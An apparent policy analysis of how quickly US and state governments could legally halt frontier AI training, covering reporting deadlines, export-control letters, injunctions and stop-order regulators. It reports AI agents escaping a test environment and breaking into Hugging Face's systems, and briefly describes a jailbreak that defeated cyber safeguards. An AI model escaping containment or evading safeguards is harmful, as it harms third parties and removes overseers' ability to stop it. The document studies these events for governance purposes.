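# How quickly a government could legally halt frontier AI training

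## What has to happen between a danger signal and a binding stop?

Frontier AI training is how a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A training run uses many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. SB 53, California's frontier AI statute, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the statute's text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

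A government would need a legal command to interrupt a frontier training run, and US authorities attempted something close twice in 2026. On 12 June, Anthropic took two models offline after a letter from the US Commerce Department. On 28 September, Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without approved safeguards. Most frontier developers are American, so most of the relevant law is American.

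Two clocks make the legal routes comparable. The *time to bind* runs from the danger signal, meaning the first evidence, inside or outside a developer, that a training run or model may cause serious harm. It ends at the binding stop, a legal command to cease training that the developer must obey at once or face penalties. The *time to reversal* runs from the binding stop to a court decision that suspends or cancels it. Six stages make up the whole sequence:

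1. **Signal.** Evidence of danger comes into existence.
2. **Notice.** The evidence reaches a government.
3. **Decision.** An official concludes that the run has to stop and picks a legal basis.
4. **Legal instrument.** An agency, court or legislature issues the command and it takes effect. The time to bind ends here.
5. **Compliance.** The developer stops the run, and ideally somebody checks.
6. **Court review.** A judge decides whether the command stands.

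The sequence of steps can vary. An official may learn of a danger from a newspaper, and if the government seeks an injunction, a judge weighs the case before issuing any order.

### The days before any lawyer acts

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its production systems. The intruder turned out to be a group of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) that OpenAI had been testing. The agents had escaped their test environment, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

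The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system but names no owner. The company had also reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. So a public authority had notice within about five days of the first intrusion but could have done very little. An order to stop has to be addressed to someone, and nobody outside OpenAI knew who that was, and apparently OpenAI didn't know either.

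*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI discovered its part in the attack. On 16 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face who the attack had affected. On 19 July OpenAI staff identified an attack on Artifactory, a store for software packages, connected it with trouble in their own cyber-testing environment, and began revoking credentials. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that it had already done so, and realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) announced its part the next day.

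That makes nine days from intrusion to attribution. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that roughly ten days passed before OpenAI confirmed it to the victim. The article adds that the models had apparently been active on the open internet for several days before anyone stopped them. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups that OpenAI asked to review the episode, examined the period from 7 July because many of the events that led to the attack happened then, according to Fortune. If a record of those events counts as a signal even when nobody has read it, attribution took thirteen days, counting from 7 July.

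A detailed account took much longer. OpenAI's 37-page technical report and the reviewers' 91-page analysis both came out on 26 August, 46 days after the intrusion began. An official who wanted evidence of that quality before signing an order would have had to wait until then.

The case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, moved more slowly. The access took place on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. Depending on the day in August, OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to learn of the access and another 10 to 40 days to report it. A deadline could have shortened the second delay, but no reporting law can directly fix the first, which was a failure of detection.

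### Deadlines for telling a government

Three sets of rules now quantify that second interval. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and later signed an overhaul that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text is the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

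In the European Union, the deadlines are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a code of practice that developers may sign as one way of meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. Those duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

| Rules | First report due | The clock starts when the developer… |
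|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in effect since 1 January 2026) | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | discovers the incident |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | becomes aware of its model's involvement |

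Every one of these periods begins with the developer's own knowledge. In the Hugging Face case OpenAI knew on 20 July. A 72-hour rule would have given it until 23 July, the EU's five days until 25 July and California's fifteen until 4 August. OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July came before all of those dates, so even the strictest rule would have done little to bring the news forward. The Medicare case looks different. Notice on 10 September would have missed a 72-hour or a five-day limit whatever day in August OpenAI found out, and would have met a fifteen-day limit only if it found out on 26 August or later. (This uses the deadlines as yardsticks. Whether any of them legally applied to that case is a separate matter.)

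The definitions matter at least as much as the deadlines. California and New York use the same list of "critical safety incidents". It has four entries:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from one incident;
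- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

The developer whose AI system broke into Hugging Face's production systems may have had no duty under SB 53 to report it. Nobody has reported deaths or a billion dollars of damage, so only the law's entry on deception could apply, and lawyers could dispute whether the cyber evaluation was "designed to elicit" what the agents did. The EU code fits such a case far better because it lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches.

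A report also has to reach someone who can act on it. In California it goes to the Office of Emergency Services, which may pass it on to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. In New York it goes to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which has similar discretion to share it. Neither office can order a halt. EU signatories may leave the root-cause analysis out of the first report and include it in later ones, which are due every four weeks until the incident is resolved, with a final report within 60 days after that. An official acting on the first report may therefore have no agreed explanation of what went wrong.

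Both state laws provide one way to report danger before anyone is hurt. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. This is probably the most likely way for a state to learn of a worrying model that is still in the laboratory, though quarterly reporting is slow. A 2023 executive order also required developers to report safety-test results to the federal Commerce Department, but President Trump rescinded it in 2025.

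The decision stage has no deadline, and information is again the constraint. Ball and Frazier (2026) write in *Kicking the Tires* that developers increasingly understand what their models can do weeks or months before the institutions that must defend against misuse can prepare. They propose that developers voluntarily give new models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body inside the Commerce Department, two or three weeks before general release. The government could then find a danger signal itself, which would nearly eliminate the notice stage. This would help only with finished models, though, because a training run still in progress would be visible only to its developer.

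### Four kinds of legal command

An **order to one party** is a command from an executive agency to a named company. It may be an immediately effective order, which binds before any hearing, or an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it now needs an export licence for a named item or activity. The June letter to Anthropic is an example of an order to one party. The agency can draft such an order in hours because it does not have to define a class of companies or wait for public comment. However, a statute must already cover the company and the conduct, and the agency must give the company a fair chance to object, either beforehand or soon afterwards. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect few constitutional problems with giving companies that chance, but advise regulators to specify what entitlement a laboratory has to develop a model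 and when that entitlement begins. The order binds only the named company, so its rivals can continue.

A **general rule** is an agency regulation that binds everyone who fits a description, such as every developer with a run above a given computing threshold. Ordinarily the agency publishes a proposal, collects comments, answers the significant ones and publishes the final rule, which takes effect at least 30 days later. The good-cause exception lets an agency skip the comment period when comment is impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Agencies using this exception often issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before they collect comments. A general rule suits a danger common to several developers, or one whose source nobody has identified. Mark and Scher think the ordinary procedure may be too burdensome for a field that moves as fast as AI.

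A **court injunction**, the route Florida chose, is a judge's command to a party in a lawsuit. A temporary restraining order (TRO) briefly freezes conduct until the judge can hear both sides. A preliminary injunction comes after that hearing and lasts while the case proceeds. A company that disobeys either is in contempt of court. The official who sues needs no power of their own to stop training, but does need a legal claim, for instance under consumer-protection or public-nuisance law, and evidence that will persuade a judge.

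A **statute**, an act of a legislature, can forbid training directly or give an agency the power to forbid it. It is usually the slowest of the four instruments to produce, but it is the only one that creates new authority, since the other three depend on existing law.

A statute could also require the government's decision before training begins. Mark and Scher discuss approval regulation, under which a developer would first need a government licence, much as a company needs permission to build a nuclear reactor or test a drug on people. A training run without approval would then be unlawful from the start. If a danger appeared during an approved run, officials would still need a way to suspend the licence, but they would already have a file on the project and a clear legal power to use.

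### Whether any US statute names training

As the law stood in autumn 2026, no American statute appears to give an official an express power to halt an AI training run. In the fullest survey of federal powers, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* (2024), the Institute for Law & AI asked whether the executive branch could track and license AI hardware, the creation of frontier models and their release without new legislation, and its short answer was no. The powers it found most promising come from statutes on defence production, export control, economic emergencies, federal funding and consumer protection, none of which Congress wrote with AI training in mind. The institute deliberately erred on the side of including too much, even listing the Atomic Energy Act and copyright law, so the lack of an express halting power in its survey is fairly strong evidence that none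 existed.

Some of the listed powers could still affect training indirectly. The government could make safe development a condition of federal contracts, though a developer could avoid that condition by giving up the contracts. The Federal Trade Commission has reached settlements in data cases that required companies to delete models built with illegally collected data, but that requirement came at the end of a case.

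Later writing on federal power supports the same conclusion. Mark and Scher, in September 2025, concluded that Congress would have to pass new legislation before agencies could run an approval regime. They rely partly on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic and political importance. Ball and Frazier, in May 2026, argued that the administration lacked authority even to make developers submit models for testing. If they are right, authority to stop training is even harder to find. Ball and Frazier do identify one emergency power whose trigger fits AI reasonably well. The head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency can act on a finding that a significant cyber incident is likely to occur imminently, but that finding releases money and technical help for potential victims and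 imposes no obligation on the developer.

California and New York each came closer to a binding stop, then dropped the relevant provision. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to build shutdown mechanisms into frontier models. SB 53 dropped that requirement, as Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* notes. California's Attorney General enforces SB 53 through civil penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). In New York, an earlier version of the RAISE Act would have let the Attorney General seek injunctions, as well as fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as Willkie (2025) reported. The text that takes effect in January 2027 cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and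 omits the injunctions, though it preserves any remedies available under other laws.

Two provisions of the New York act come closest to a stop. One forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This explicitly bans development, but the ban depends on paperwork about ownership and contacts. The penalty is $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, which is close to nothing for a company with a frontier training budget.

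The other provision requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty from one that does not. If a developer promised in its framework to stop training at some danger threshold, that promise would become a legal duty. But the duty is weak because the developer can amend its own framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days of the change.

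### What a developer does when it stops a run

Physically stopping a training run is easy. Hardware fails often in clusters of this size, so engineers regularly save a checkpoint, a set of files that holds the model's weights and the state of the training software. To stop a run, they save a final checkpoint, end the job, and leave the chips idle or give them other work. They can resume from that checkpoint later, so the developer loses time and the use of very expensive equipment but keeps what the model has learned.

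In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) describe shutting down AI systems as relatively straightforward while the systems remain inside data centres, but doubt that it is feasible once a system has spread across personal computers. Compliance should therefore take hours at most for a training run in a known building.

Deciding what the order covers is harder. Barnett and colleagues separate three capacities a government might want: restricting training, restricting post-training (further tuning after the main run) and restricting inference (the ordinary running of a model). A command to "stop training" leaves the last checkpoint on the developer's servers, where staff can keep using it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so a halt that covered only training might not have applied to them. Reinforcement learning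 makes training and inference harder to separate, because the model acts in test environments as part of its training. A lawyer drafting the order quickly would do well to use SB 53's definition, which counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together with the original run, and to address internal use separately.

Withdrawing a released model differs from halting a training run, so the experience of June 2026 only partly applies. Customers notice within minutes when a company takes a hosted model offline, but nobody outside the company can tell when it stops a training run, and chips that have moved to another job look much like chips still working on the original one. Barnett and colleagues rate data-centre inspections as technically ready for use and software monitoring of chips as far from ready. Inspectors would still need a legal right to enter the building.

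The legal basis for stopping a release also differs from that for stopping training. A release involves customers, often foreign ones, so trade and consumer law can apply. Training can take place wholly inside one company, with no sale, export or consumer. SB 53 reflects this difference by requiring a developer to publish a report about a new model only when it deploys the model. However, once a developer has published a model's weights, a withdrawal cannot reach the copies. Barnett and colleagues point out that authorities can prevent such spread by preventing the training.

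### The test a judge applies

Court review can come before a stop, when a government asks for an injunction, or after one, when a developer asks a judge to lift an agency's order. Either way the first ruling is usually about interim relief, meaning what happens while the case goes on. The Supreme Court set out the federal test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The party that wants a preliminary injunction must show that:

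1. it is likely to succeed on the merits;
2. it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
3. the balance of hardships tips in its favour;
4. the order is in the public interest.

Courts apply much the same four factors to a TRO and to a stay, which suspends a government action or another court's order while a case continues. Under *Nken v. Holder* (2009), the last two factors merge when the government is the party opposing a stay, because the government's interest is the public interest. The federal appeals court that covers California, where several frontier developers are based, also accepts a somewhat weaker case on the merits ("serious questions") if the hardships tip sharply towards the requesting party.

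A government that asks a judge to halt training will probably find irreparable harm the hardest element to prove. Its evidence will usually concern something an existing model did in testing or in use, so it has to explain why further training, rather than careless testing, will cause harm before a trial can take place. A developer that challenges a halt has a promising case on the merits where the agency has stretched an old statute, but its irreparable harm is less obvious. Courts do not usually treat lost money as irreparable if the loser can recover it later, and a checkpoint preserves the work. The developer would answer that it cannot recover a lost lead over its competitors, and that damages from the federal government are often unavailable.

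A free speech claim could shift that balance. Courts treat even a brief loss of First Amendment rights as irreparable harm, so a developer that persuaded a judge that training is protected expression would be much more likely to win an injunction. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. On that view, an order to stop producing weights would be easier to defend in court than one that forbids researchers to publish their methods. They would class a ban on publishing as a classic prior restraint, which a government can justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The law is unsettled. The leading case, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, concerned encryption software in the 1990s and never reached the Supreme Court.

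## How did the Commerce Department take two AI models offline in one evening, and could the same letter stop training?

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had heavy safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. The Commerce Department's letter came three days later, and Anthropic switched both versions off for all users that evening.

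The letter is probably the best evidence so far of how fast the US executive branch can act against a frontier developer. But it restricted access to finished models, and the law behind it concerns exports. A similar letter could make a training run harder to staff or keep it from moving abroad, but it probably couldn't stop a run by a team of Americans in the United States.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

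The warning came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, according to Fortune (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about an unrelated subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. The government therefore learned of the problem largely by chance, and no reporting law seems to have played a part.

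Senior officials, including Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. At 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, the government called Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further explanation, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Both models were still up when the deadline passed.

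According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Both models were offline within hours.

Some later accounts, including Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), say the letter set the 90-minute deadline. Axios, which has a more precise chronology, says the deadline was given in the phone call. The difference affects how to measure the time the government took to bind Anthropic legally, because a phone call of this kind has no legal force. Anthropic let the deadline pass, then complied the same evening once it had a signed letter backed by penalties.

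If Jassy and Bessent spoke during working hours, the letter came roughly 24 to 32 hours after their conversation, and officials spent most of that time on persuasion. Amazon made its discovery earlier, but it's hard to say how much earlier. Three days after the letter, Fortune (2026) reported that it was still unclear when Amazon had first contacted Anthropic.

### Why a limit on foreigners shut out everyone

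Commerce did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times ran its report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company now needed an "individually-validated license" before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the models. The requirement covered every destination in the world and any "foreign person", wherever located. It applied until further notice, with civil and criminal penalties for violations. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

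So Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving American users. It suspended access for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Reddie (2026) adds in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

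The June shutdown is less repeatable than it looks. While the models were offline, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. A developer that can identify its foreign users would respond to the same letter by cutting them off and continuing to serve Americans.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The government's version comes mostly from David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote on X that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak and that Amodei refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Sacks described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and the export control as a reluctant last resort.

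Anthropic first said, on 12 June, that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique. According to the company, someone had asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and the model had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. In a fuller account on 30 June, Anthropic acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. But it said that every other model it put through the same tests could produce the same demonstration, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5.

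The public evidence favors Anthropic. It ran the tests itself, but it named the models, so anyone with access to Amazon's report could repeat the tests. Spencer Fane notes that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic also said that researchers at Commerce's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both its old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

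The government has published no technical rebuttal. It may have had reasons it couldn't share. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions anonymous claims that a China-linked group might have reached Mythos through the exploit. Fable and Mythos also share one underlying model, so only Fable's safeguards kept the public from the stronger cyber capabilities. An official could reasonably have worried that a small flaw in those safeguards, found in the first days, meant larger ones would be found later.

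Whoever was right, Commerce did not have to settle the question before it acted.

### How one letter can bind at once

The legal mechanism works in five steps.

1. **A statute gives Commerce jurisdiction.** The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department control exports of "dual-use" items, meaning civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security does this through the Export Administration Regulations.
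2. **The department identifies a controlled item.** The regulations cover intangible "technology" as well as physical goods. Technology here means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item.
3. **The department sends an "is informed" letter.** Ordinarily the bureau publishes a rule that adds an item to a control list, and everyone who exports the item then needs a licence. An "is informed" letter puts that duty on one company alone, from the moment the company receives it.
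4. **The deemed-export rule extends the duty to people inside the United States.** A company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person in California has, in law, exported it to that person's home country. Rozenshtein explains that US citizens and lawful permanent residents fall outside the rule. A French engineer on a work visa falls inside it.
5. **Penalties make the letter effective.** A wilful violation of the Act can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

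Another provision of the Act, 50 U.S.C. 4821, removes most of the procedure that would slow another agency down. The Administrative Procedure Act is the general law on how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them. Section 4821 exempts export-control functions from that law's rulemaking requirements, so Commerce doesn't have to take public comment or show good cause for skipping it. It also exempts them from the law's chapter on judicial review, so a company that receives a letter can't bring the usual claim that the agency acted arbitrarily or without enough evidence.

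The company can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded the powers Congress gave it. The second argument rarely succeeds, as the Supreme Court noted in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). The exemption therefore lets the letter bind the company sooner and probably means it would take longer to reverse.

Commerce had used such letters before, mainly on chips. It has fairly regularly sent them to American exporters of semiconductors and chip-making equipment, often ahead of a broader public restriction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. On 26 August 2022, for example, it told Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, that sales of its A100 and H100 chips to China needed a licence with immediate effect. The public rule on advanced chips came out six weeks later, on 7 October.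 Nvidia received further letters in 2025, according to HSF Kramer.

Those letters are a good precedent for the June letter's speed, but not for its breadth. A chip letter typically covers a product going to a particular country or buyer. The June letter applied to every foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

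### The weak points in the legal basis

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the fullest legal account, identifies two grounds in the letter. The first is section 4817(b)(1) of the Act, which covers interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The second is section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military-intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

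Each ground has a problem. Section 4817 contains its own procedure for identifying an emerging technology. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process they believe the section requires, and what authority would have let him skip it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The exemption in section 4821 may not help the department, because it exempts the department from the Administrative Procedure Act but not from the export statute's own requirements.

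The problem with section 744.22 is its scope. Mayer Brown accepts that the finding of risk has some factual basis in the models' reported offensive abilities. But the provision names particular countries, and the firm knows of no precedent for using it to restrict every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

A deeper objection is that using a model over the internet may not be an export. When a customer in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on a server and only text crosses the border. The bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that those opinions were still on the bureau's website in June.

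Congress has been assuming that the gap is real. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the 2018 Act to let the bureau regulate remote access to controlled items. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring (2026). Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, said afterwards that under current law physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items" (*Lawler’s Remote Access Security Act Passes House*, 2026). The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. On 25 June, with Fable 5 still offline, the advocacy group FDD Action was still urging Congress to adopt it (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

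Courts usually give little weight to a bill that hasn't passed, since Congress may only want to clarify an existing power. The bureau's three opinions are harder to dismiss.

Rozenshtein sketches what is probably the government's best reply. If "technology" includes information needed to develop or use a controlled item, a model's answer explaining how to carry out a cyberattack might be controlled technology, and sending that answer abroad would be an export. This would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters were too weak to catch them, so the legal question depends on the disputed jailbreak. Rozenshtein concludes overall that the authority was at least "facially plausible", which seems about right for an order that no court had tested.

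### A customer sued, and negotiation ended the order

Anthropic did not challenge the letter in court, HSF Kramer reports, though it was already suing over the Pentagon's decision to designate it a supply-chain risk. It had reasons to want a quick settlement. Its most powerful model was earning nothing, and the company had confidentially filed to go public a few weeks earlier.

Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company and Anthropic customer that employs developers in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked a judge to vacate the directive and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and that no export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model, according to TechRadar's *'Way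 out of line'*. Because Commerce had sent the letter to Anthropic, Legion also had to connect its own loss to the government. It argued that Anthropic had acted only under threat of enforcement.

Commerce lifted the controls seven days after Legion filed its challenge, apparently before any judge had ruled. A court would probably then have dismissed the case, since courts usually dismiss challenges to orders that no longer exist. Legion could respond that Commerce had kept the option of reimposing the controls.

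Negotiation ended the order. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. Tom Brown, a co-founder, later led talks with Lutnick and others, and officials told the company that they would lift the restrictions once it had met their security concerns, according to Fortune (2026). The Treasury, the National Security Agency and two White House offices joined the technical discussions, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). One source told Axios that Washington had involved far more agencies than a single technical issue would normally need.

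On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 without a licence and exempted those partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* puts the number of organisations at around 100. Fable 5 stayed offline until Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access the next day.

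In return, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. It had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal.

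The Commerce Department lifted its own order after 18 days, so the case doesn't show how long it would take to get such an order overturned. Bargaining may be faster than litigation for a developer whose main product is offline, but in this case the developer made commitments that no statute required.

### What a similar letter could do to a training run

Nothing in the June letter forbade training. Anthropic's American staff could lawfully go on working with both models and could train their successors.

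If officials learned that a half-trained model was already showing dangerous abilities and wanted to use the same kind of letter to stop it, they would have to find something in the training run that counts as an export.

A letter meant to stop training would have the best chance if it targeted foreign staff. It could name the unfinished model, its weights and its training code as controlled technology, and the developer would then need a licence before letting any foreign person work with them. Fortune reported that the June letter had this effect at Anthropic, where non-citizen employees could no longer have used or worked on the two models. Frontier developers rely heavily on foreign researchers, so losing them overnight would hurt the developers' work. Rozenshtein warns that the restriction might even remove some of the people best able to fix whatever had worried the government.

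Such a letter still wouldn't stop training. A developer may not know its customers' nationalities, but American employers have to check each new hire's right to work, so it could identify its foreign staff, revoke their access within hours and leave the run to the others. Much of a training run is automatic once it has started, and engineers mainly watch it and deal with failures. The developer might pause for a few days to reorganise its teams, but the law would not require this. The affected employees could also regain access quickly if Commerce relented, as it did for Anthropic's foreign staff after two weeks.

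Export law fits weights better than any other part of a training run, because weights are information that someone can copy and send. Commerce's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended export controls to the weights of advanced models, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule and has not enforced it. A letter on weights could stop a developer from saving checkpoints to a data centre in another country, or from spreading one run across sites in several countries. It would not affect a run at a single American site, because the weights never leave. In the regulations, the June letter's phrase "transfer (in-country)" means a change of user or use within a foreign country, not a movement inside the United States.

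Restrictions on chips have the same limit. A letter to Nvidia can hold up a shipment to the Gulf or to Malaysia, which could delay an American developer that planned to train there. It would not stop a run in progress, because the developer already has the chips. Nor would it cover chips that a company buys for a data centre in Ohio, since those are not exports. According to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*, current controls don't even prevent a Chinese cloud company from buying controlled chips for a data centre it owns in the United States.

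The law on cloud access may change. If the Remote Access Security Act passed, Commerce could require a licence when foreigners rent American chips over a network. That could halt a Chinese developer's run on rented hardware, which is roughly what the bill's supporters want. But Williams's *US House moves to extend AI chip export controls to the cloud* describes the bill as covering remote access by a "foreign person", so an American team that logs in to an American cluster would remain outside it. Before requiring a licence, the government would also have to find that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

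The 2018 Act contains one power that doesn't depend on anything crossing a border. It allows controls on what US persons do, wherever they are, to support foreign weapons programmes or foreign military, security and intelligence services. Commerce could try to use this power against a developer that trained a model for a foreign army. Using it against a developer of a general-purpose model with no such customer would be hard to justify.

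Lutnick's letter applied to exports, re-exports and transfers, so the same letter would not stop an ordinary training run that involves none of these. For example, a developer might train a model in Texas on chips it has already installed, limit access to the weights and code to citizens and permanent residents, and keep the checkpoints in the building. Officials could draft and deliver a letter in an evening, but the company could comply fully and continue training.

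The government might argue that the finished model will eventually reach foreigners, or that foreign spies could steal it. The first argument supports requiring a licence when the company releases the model, and the second supports better security. Neither makes the training itself an export, and a judge who applied the major questions doctrine would be unlikely to extend the law to cover it. An all-American team is unusual at a frontier developer today, but a company that stood to lose a large training run would have a strong reason to assemble one.

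Officials could still restrict foreign access to a developer's released models, as they did in June, and offer to lift the restriction if the developer stopped the training run. The threat of a restriction might be enough, without a letter. On 26 June, two weeks after the Anthropic order, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners at the government's request. A developer facing such a threat might well agree to pause training within a day or two. If it refused, it would lose foreign customers, but it would break no law by continuing to train.

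## How fast do regulators with stop-order powers act, and does any hold one over AI training?

In June, the Commerce Department could restrict Anthropic's models only by treating access to them as an export. By contrast, Congress has given the regulators of aircraft, nuclear reactors, mines and pesticides the power to stop a dangerous activity directly, with an order that takes effect before the target has had a hearing.

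Regulators with stop-order powers can act very quickly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the same day it received the evidence it relied on. But an agency needs evidence before it can issue a stop order, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) once took eleven years to go from its first demand for data to an emergency order. No American agency appears to hold a comparable power over AI training, and most of the recent proposals concern the release of models.

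### Four powers to stop first and hear objections later

An official makes the finding that the statute requires, puts the facts in writing, and signs. The details vary quite a lot:

| Power | Required finding | Who decides | Review after the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA emergency order, 49 U.S.C. 46105(c) | An emergency related to air safety requires immediate action | FAA Administrator | FAA must begin a proceeding immediately; 60 days to petition a federal appeals court |
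| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) order, 10 CFR 2.202 | Public health, safety or interest requires immediate effect, or the violation is wilful | The Commission, or senior staff acting for it | 20 days to answer and demand a hearing |
| Mine withdrawal order, 30 U.S.C. 817(a) | An imminent danger exists | A mine inspector | 30 days to apply to an independent review commission |
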